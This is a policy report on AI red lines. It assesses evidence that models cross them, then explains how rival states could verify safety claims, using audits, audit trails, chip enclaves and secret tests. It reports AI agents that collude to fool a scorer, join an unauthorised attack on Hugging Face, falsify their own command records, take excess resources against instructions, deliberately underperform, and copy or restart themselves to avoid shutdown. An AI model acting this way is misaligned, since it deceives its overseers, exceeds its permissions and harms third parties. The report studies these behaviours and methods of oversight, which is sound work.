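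Laboratory tests show that AI models are rapidly improving at hacking. UK AISI reports that models could complete half of its apprentice-level tasks in 2025, up from just over 10 per cent in early 2024. In 2025 it also tested the first model to complete tasks that normally require more than ten years of experience. However, these tasks are practice exercises, so they do not measure the "serious" losses in the red line.

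The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face had a real victim. The fullest independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). On 8 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises, intending each agent to work alone. Some exercises were impossible because of a design mistake. Agents given these exercises began looking for ways to cheat, and found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

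Many of the messages were about fooling the program that scored the exercises. This work led to the attack on Hugging Face, which about 700 agents joined. METR's investigators concluded that the main purpose was to learn how the scoring program worked, rather than to steal answers. Agents joined even though they recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

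The word "autonomously" applies because nobody had asked for the attack. "Serious" is harder to judge because the investigators studied how the agents behaved, not how much damage they did. But the signatories prohibited the ability to cause serious losses, so the red line could be crossed even if Hugging Face lost little. Agents that can break into a large technology company over several days could probably do serious damage if a task rewarded it. The line has probably been crossed, though a strict reader could fairly insist on evidence of the damage.

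The term "AI system" also matters here, because it could mean one copy of the model or several working together. The agents achieved things together that none could have achieved alone, partly because some took part in experiments that risked failing their own exercise. A regulator who tested one copy at a time might have found the model below the red line.

The inquiry had limits. Three investigators worked at OpenAI for six days in total. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which were so long that they had to rely on AI agents for much of the reading, though they described the agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information before publication, but METR said that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. It also acknowledged that it made some drafting and editing decisions partly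 to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders. These limits affect the finer details more than the main facts, which rest on a large record of the messages themselves.

### Power seeking

There is no agreed test of whether a system "unduly" increases its power. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest experimental measure, a count of how often agents took more computing resources than a job needed. It tested 21 open and closed models. In one task, an agent had to keep an online service responding within 50 milliseconds while demand rose. It could start more copies of its own service, but the instructions did not mention copying.

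Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 both started copies and completed the job in all ten trials, so success rate alone would not distinguish them. But Qwen started more copies than needed in every trial, 66 in total, while Claude started 20 in total and never more than needed.

The researchers then told the agents not to use the cluster's resources, an instruction that conflicted with their task. OpenAI's o4-mini started copies in two of ten trials, down from nine, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet no longer started any. Claude Sonnet 4, which had seemed restrained, still started copies in all ten trials. Counting excess copies therefore does not detect disobedience.

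It is a stretch to call taking six servers where two would do a bid for power, since an anxious human administrator might do the same. The Hugging Face incident is a better candidate for power-seeking. One agent became the main organiser on the message board. It sent other agents hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, according to METR. Some of those agents passed work on to others.

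The organiser plainly increased its influence, and nobody had authorised it to direct anyone, but it used that influence to get past the scoring program. The IDAIS text forbids "actions to unduly increase" a system's power, and "to" can refer to either an aim or a result. If it refers to an aim, the organiser may not have crossed the line, because influence was only a means. Reading it as a result is more useful to a regulator, who can observe what an agent gained much more easily than what it was aiming for. On that reading the organiser crossed the line, although its influence lasted only a few days.

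### Deception

Models have some of the abilities they would need to mislead their testers "consistently" about the other four red lines. When told to, they can deliberately score badly on dangerous tasks while doing harmless tasks as well as before. UK AISI confirmed this in its own tests, even for open models several generations behind the most advanced. Its methods for detecting deliberate low scores worked less well on a larger model with a more complicated task, partly because an honest mistake can look like a deliberate one.

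The signatories' red line on deception covers regulators as well as designers, so a model could cross it while following its developer's instructions. A dishonest developer could tell a model to mislead regulators just before an official test, and a model that reliably obeyed would have crossed the line. The published tests do not show that any model could do this consistently against a determined regulator.

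To look for deception that models had not been instructed to carry out, the institute used an automatic monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts from its past tests. It found no case in which a model's written reasoning showed an intention to underperform, although in a few cases models noticed the test and acted differently. The true rate was probably below about 1 in 900 if the monitor would have caught every case, or 1 in 450 if it would have caught only half. The search might miss a model that underperformed without writing down its reasons.

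The incident provides the clearest example of falsified records. Some of OpenAI's agents worked out how to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. METR found successful falsification, all on a small scale, in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. The agents were trying to hide how they had obtained an answer because they wrongly assumed that the scoring program would check. This was deception, but it does not meet the Beijing definition because it was aimed at an automatic scorer, concerned cheating in an exercise rather than one of the other red lines, and affected a minority of transcripts.

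That offers little reassurance, because the same technique could hide a forbidden copy or a cyberattack from a human reader. A Shanghai-style safety test that relied on the record of an agent's actions would need a way to confirm that the record was accurate.

### A tendency, or a response to the test?

Researchers disagree about whether such results show how AI systems tend to behave or only how they respond to a contrived situation. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that outside experts raised this issue about the 2026 replication study, in which researchers told the models to replicate, gave them the tools and pointed them at systems full of known weaknesses.

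The objection is weak against the three Beijing red lines that prohibit abilities. It is much stronger against claims about behaviour, such as the Shanghai signatories' statement that some systems already show a propensity to undermine their creators' control. It would also matter for any regulator that adopted the behavioural red lines proposed in Shanghai.

Pan and colleagues report one case in which a system copied itself to another machine without being told to. They had told it, in a file, that an upgrade would permanently shut down the old version, and had asked it to keep the system running and preserve its work during the upgrade. This is weak evidence that the system tends to copy itself unprompted, because a request to keep the system running is nearly a request for a copy, and they describe only one trial. In another scenario, a system found a way to restart itself after the researchers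 stopped it, but they had told it to prevent its own shutdown.

Zhang and colleagues tried to answer the objection by giving agents ordinary jobs that did not mention copying, and concluded that more than half showed a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled replication. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes a similar test and treats an agent's own decision to copy itself as the direct source of the risk. UK AISI, by contrast, reported in 2025 that there was no evidence yet of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

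The disagreement is partly about definitions. System administrators routinely start another instance of a busy service, and an agent with that job may reasonably assume it has permission. The Beijing text requires "explicit" approval, so that assumption is not enough. Even Claude's 20 copies would break the rule if an agent's service counts as the system itself, but that is doubtful for a closed model.

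A behaviour that depends on the set-up can still reveal something about the model. One added instruction stopped Claude 3.7 Sonnet from copying but made no difference to Claude Sonnet 4, so the models themselves differed. Such results are best judged by whether the test conditions resemble ordinary use. With only ten trials per setting, small differences mean little. If an agent took too many resources in seven trials without step-by-step reasoning and in five with it, the difference may be due to chance.

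The Hugging Face attack makes it harder to attribute such behavior to contrived tests, because nobody designed the impossible exercises as a trap. Agents in ordinary companies will also be given impossible tasks. However, OpenAI had assigned these agents hacking exercises, and at least one of the models was an internal one that the company called highly persistent. About 700 of the 1,200 agents on the message board joined the attack, but that proportion doesn't apply to agents in general, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands and the board attracted those already looking for a way to cheat.

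To find the cause, investigators would have to compare the same models under different conditions and examine how OpenAI trained them. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to ask whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's remedies would remove the cause. METR acknowledges that a full inquiry could take weeks or months. The cause would affect what a regulator should require. If the impossible exercises were mainly to blame, better checks on the tasks might be enough, but if training rewarded cheating, the same behaviour could appear even when nothing was wrong with the task.

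## How one state could check another's safety claims

When a company's agents forge the record of their own commands, its regulator can order an inspection, but a foreign government has no such power. This makes governments reluctant to restrain their own developers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) quotes US Vice President JD Vance, who was asked about pausing dangerous AI development and answered that he did not know, partly because China might not pause as well.

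Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) explain in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* why restraint by one state may achieve little. If careless AI development made it easier for terrorists to get weapons of mass destruction, a state that alone imposed strict rules would weaken its own AI industry and still face terrorists using other countries' models.

Full inspection would show whether a state's safety claims were true, but no government would agree to it, because a rival could copy the file containing a model's weights, the billions of numbers set in training. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the ideal as a scheme that proves one side is following the rules while protecting both sides' most important secrets. It adds that a method good enough for road traffic data would not be good enough for state secrets or the Coca-Cola formula.

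The Venice signatories asked for verification methods that protect secrets. They named independent audits, software audit trails and mechanisms on AI chips as possibilities, but did not describe how any of them would work.

The dialogues' participants were encouraged by arms control, where trusted verification had made agreements possible. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, inspectors could tell types of missile apart by measuring neutrons. No detector can show whether an AI model is dangerous, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that AI has no accepted equivalent to these measurements.

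### Independent audits

Auditors read a developer's documents, interview its staff and repeat its tests. They can check things that no machine records, such as whether a manager overruled the safety team. But they also learn a great deal that they can't unlearn, such as how a new training method works, so secrecy depends on their discretion. According to an article in Lawfare, a human inspector can't be inspected as thoroughly as a piece of code, which everyone involved can check down to the last byte.

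A dishonest developer could show auditors a compliant project while running the real one elsewhere, or coach its staff before interviews. Baker and colleagues suggest protected channels for whistleblowers as a partial answer. These channels need little new technology, but how well they work depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are.

Audits are the most mature of the three routes, at least in their simpler forms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets out levels of assurance for them. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that the highest level would involve short-notice inspections, tests that destroy samples of hardware, and continuous monitoring for deliberate deception. The designers of these levels do not consider the highest one feasible yet, but it is the one a state would want when checking a rival.

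*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that more access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can make up for missing technology. Inspections are possible now, but they make the secrecy problem worse.

### Software audit trails

An audit trail is a record of which code, data and models a developer's computers used. The developer can keep the record and give inspectors only a digital fingerprint of each part, a short string that a standard formula computes from a file. Nobody can work back from the string to the file, but changing anything in the file changes the string, so the developer cannot secretly rewrite the record later.

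Ansari describes proposals in which the developer saves copies of the weights at intervals during training. Inspectors rerun some randomly chosen intervals on computers that both sides trust. If the result matches the next saved copy, that part of the record is probably genuine.

Random checks catch large frauds much better than small ones. Suppose the record has 1,000 intervals and the developer has faked 50 of them. An inspector who reruns 60 has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one fake. If the developer faked only one, the chance falls to 6 per cent.

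Leaving a training run out of the record altogether is even easier. To catch such omissions, Baker and colleagues propose comparing the record with measurements such as power use. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in 30 days. If the sensors suggest that the chips were busy throughout and the record covers only 6 million chip-hours, the developer has to account for the other 1.2 million. The method will miss any unrecorded computing smaller than its margin of error.

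Nobody had a working system of this kind for frontier training in 2026. Ansari lists proof of training among the methods that still need research, because the protocols are at an early stage. Reruns rarely give identical numbers, so inspectors must allow some difference, and cheating within that margin can go undetected.

### Mechanisms on AI chips

Some chips can already produce evidence of how they are being used. The most useful feature for verification is the secure enclave, a protected area whose memory the hardware encrypts so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. The chip can also sign a report showing which software is running in the enclave. Without seeing the model, a state could thus learn that a particular safety test ran.

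Chips could also reveal their location. Signals cannot travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. If a signal goes from a trusted server to a chip and back within two thousandths of a second, the chip must be within about 300 kilometres of the server. Ansari rates the software version of this check as achievable in the near term. On-chip meters that count calculations are further off. They would show whether a training run exceeded an agreed size. NVIDIA's H100 chip has counters, but its designers meant them for debugging, and the owner could tamper with them.

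Someone trying to cheat could extract the secret key from a chip, or infer the chip's contents from its power use and timing. Researchers have repeatedly broken into SGX, an earlier enclave technology from Intel. The chip maker might also have built in a back door. Ansari thinks that no chip can resist a determined state forever, so governments should aim for hardware that reveals tampering, much as nuclear inspectors do.

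Companies already sell enclaves to protect customers' data from cloud providers, but Ansari considers them not ready for use against a hostile government. He also thinks current enclaves on AI chips could not protect a job spread over many chips, which is how companies train their largest models.

### One claim, checked from start to finish

In this example, an American developer claims that its new model is below the early-warning threshold for cyberattacks, and a Chinese authority wants to check. The threshold is a score of 30 per cent at finding hidden flaws in short pieces of code, and the developer reports 22 per cent. The numbers are invented, but most of the procedure follows *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026).

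Before anyone runs a test, the developer commits to one version of the model by computing the fingerprint of its weights and giving it to the authority. Meanwhile, the authority writes 400 new tasks and keeps them secret, because a developer that knew them could train the model to fail them.

One side then starts an enclave on a rented machine. Starting it gives that side no special power except to switch the machine off. The authority sends the enclave a random number, and the enclave returns a signed report containing that number and the fingerprints of its software. The number proves that the report is new. The signature leads back to the chip maker, which vouches for the chip. Both sides have already built the same software from its public source code, so each can compare the fingerprints with its own.

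The developer now uploads the encrypted weights, and the authority uploads the encrypted tasks. The enclave computes a fingerprint of the weights received, and the authority compares that fingerprint with the one it already has. If the developer has sent a weaker model, the two fingerprints will differ.

The program that runs the model may contain trade secrets too, and the authority will worry that this program could leak the tasks. Trask and colleagues let the developer black out the sensitive passages if software in the enclave confirms that they use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out. The same rule applies to the authority's marking program. Once both sides approve, the test runs, and only the total score leaves the enclave.

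The model solves 88 of the 400 tasks, or 22 per cent. Allowing for chance, its true rate is probably between 18 and 26 per cent, which supports the claim. With only 100 tasks, the range would have been about 14 to 30 per cent, which reaches the threshold.

The authority has learned only the score, a whole number between 0 and 400, which can carry at most log₂ 401 ≈ 8.6 bits of information. The weights of a large model take up trillions of bits, so even a test designed to steal the model could not leak it through the score.

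### What happened when Google tried it

Trask and colleagues ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's lighter models. They used secret prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, on topics including weapons and cyberattacks. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, evaluated the answers. A separate test with Singapore's AI Safety Institute used that institute's own prompts. The encryption adds less than 5 per cent to the computing work. Legal agreements and code review were a greater obstacle than the added computing.

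The test fell short of the imaginary one in ways that would matter to a rival. Google did not have time to rewrite its program using only open-source components, so outsiders could not inspect all of it. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Google also owned the model and the cloud, its services signed and verified the enclave's report, and it employs many of the paper's authors. The test shows that two organisations on good terms can keep their secrets from each other, but a Chinese authority would probably not accept the same arrangement.

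Even on a neutral cloud, both states would still have to trust the chip. The enclave in this test relied on Intel and NVIDIA, both American companies. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verification for International AI Governance* that nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip after manufacture without destroying it. They propose a neutral data centre that both sides would build, inspect and guard together.

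### What a correct score leaves open

An enclave proves that the test ran correctly, but the model might still have scored badly on purpose. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) recommends secret tests partly to stop developers from training a model to underperform on specific tasks. Secret tests do not help if the developer has trained the model to do badly at anything that looks like hacking, or if the model recognises the test. UK AISI's difficulty in detecting deliberate low scores therefore applies here too.

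The developer might also switch to a different model after the test. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes publishing certified results in a public register so that users can check whether they are using the tested model. The protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) checks only a few random parts of the calculation, so it takes milliseconds instead of minutes. It detects a model that behaves very differently from the promised one but could miss a small change, such as the removal of a single safeguard.

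Finally, the developer could have a second, more dangerous model that it never declared, and no test of the first model would reveal it. Baker and colleagues treat the search for undeclared computing as a separate task that requires finding hidden data centres and accounting for how known ones are used.

### How long the rest may take

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, looked for checks that could be in place within about a year, including checks on whether exported chips are still where they should be and who is using them. They think these checks could later help monitor international agreements. Harack and colleagues instead asked what rivals could verify if they made a serious effort for five years.

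| What states want to check | Readiness | Time still needed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres, by visiting them | Usable now, but labour-intensive | None for the basic method | Ansari |
| Location and users of exported chips | Partly ready | About one year | Avellar and Grunewald |
| Data passing between chips, with added devices | Needs development | Perhaps several months of focused work, longer at large scale | Harack and colleagues |
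| Rules on computing in data centres | Not verifiable between rivals | A few years of serious effort | Harack and colleagues |
| Amount of computing, with new chip features | No working prototype | 18 months to 4 years, then 4 more for the chips to spread | Ansari |

The last row adds up to between five and a half and eight years, so a government that started in late 2026 could not rely on new chips until about 2032 to 2034. Harack and colleagues are more optimistic, mainly because they would put new devices in network equipment rather than in the chips, so existing data centres could use them. Baker and colleagues also favour such devices, but expect that cheats could get round both the devices and the chip features until much more research is done.

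Each of these estimates assumes that somebody pays for the work, so none is a forecast. The optimistic ones are also less independent than they look, because Miles Brundage of AVERI is an author of the papers by Harack et al., Baker et al. and Trask et al.

The slowest methods would also work best if introduced before advanced chip manufacturing spreads. Only a few companies can make these chips today, so a small number of governments could require new features in nearly all of them. Ansari expects this to change as manufacturing spreads, perhaps at about the time the features are ready.

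Some Venice proposals may remain unverifiable for longer. Harack and colleagues ask whether, after five years of effort, states could verify agreements on detecting and responding to computing emergencies, and answer only "maybe". This is a problem for tripwires, since a state has to know that its rival will report an escaped model.

### Could rivals build the tools together?

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) treats this question most fully. The paper considers four risks of working with a rival. Joint work might make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival in particular to catch up, expose secrets about other sensitive technology, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by planting a back door.

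They assess four kinds of work against these risks, and judge verification research and writing shared protocols to be less risky than shared infrastructure or evaluations. A method that proves how much computing a developer used does not improve anyone's model. But a computing cluster can train dangerous models as well as safe ones, and a rival may learn from a good test of hacking ability how to bring out that ability in a model.

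The paper is not independent support for the Venice proposal. Saad Siddiqui, one of its two lead authors, and Conor McGurk work at the Safe AI Forum, which runs IDAIS. Yoshua Bengio, a founder of the series, and Robert Trager, who signed the Shanghai statement, are also authors. The paper cites the Venice meeting as the place where scientists proposed cooperation on verification. Its ranking rests on the authors' judgement, with no attempt to measure the benefits. None of the 22 authors gives a Chinese institution as an affiliation, so the paper shows what one side's researchers think both sides could safely do.

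As at Venice, the main argument for joint development is that both countries would be more likely to trust the resulting tools. Bucknall and colleagues want cooperation to start at the lowest possible layer of the technology, because a trustworthy program gives little assurance if it runs on a suspect chip. Tools designed by engineers from both countries would also be more likely to work with each country's existing machines.

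Working together can also damage that trust, because a participant could insert a hidden weakness that later lets its own government pass every check. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open, with large rewards for people who find flaws. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that research on verification could help evaders. Still, a method that works only while its design is secret would be a poor basis for a treaty.

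Leaks are a greater risk with chips than with software. Engineers may need to know a processor's design in detail to add a verification feature to it, and inspectors in a data centre may see how its owner secures the site. Some proposals would reduce this risk by using separate devices that do not depend on the design of the AI chip.

States can also use verification tools against their rivals. A chip that reports its location can help enforce a treaty, but it can also help the United States enforce its export controls against China. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could concentrate power, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement built into the tools. A Chinese engineer would have good reason to ask for this safeguard before helping with such a chip.

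The talks that could settle these conditions are at an early stage. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* predicts disputes over access and relative advantage, but says the two governments' limited administrative capacity may be the more immediate obstacle.

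Rivals have strong reasons to avoid designing advanced chips together, but much weaker reasons to avoid building simple devices and open software together. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. Bucknall and colleagues explain that this was possible because the locks were simple enough to describe without revealing anything about the weapons. Harack and colleagues think rivals could use older chip factories to jointly make devices that monitor network traffic, since these do not need the latest technology.

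Harack and colleagues advise each state to develop its own tests and keep parts of them secret, so that developers cannot prepare for them. In the imaginary check, American and Chinese engineers could write the enclave's software together, and the Chinese authority could write its 400 tasks alone.
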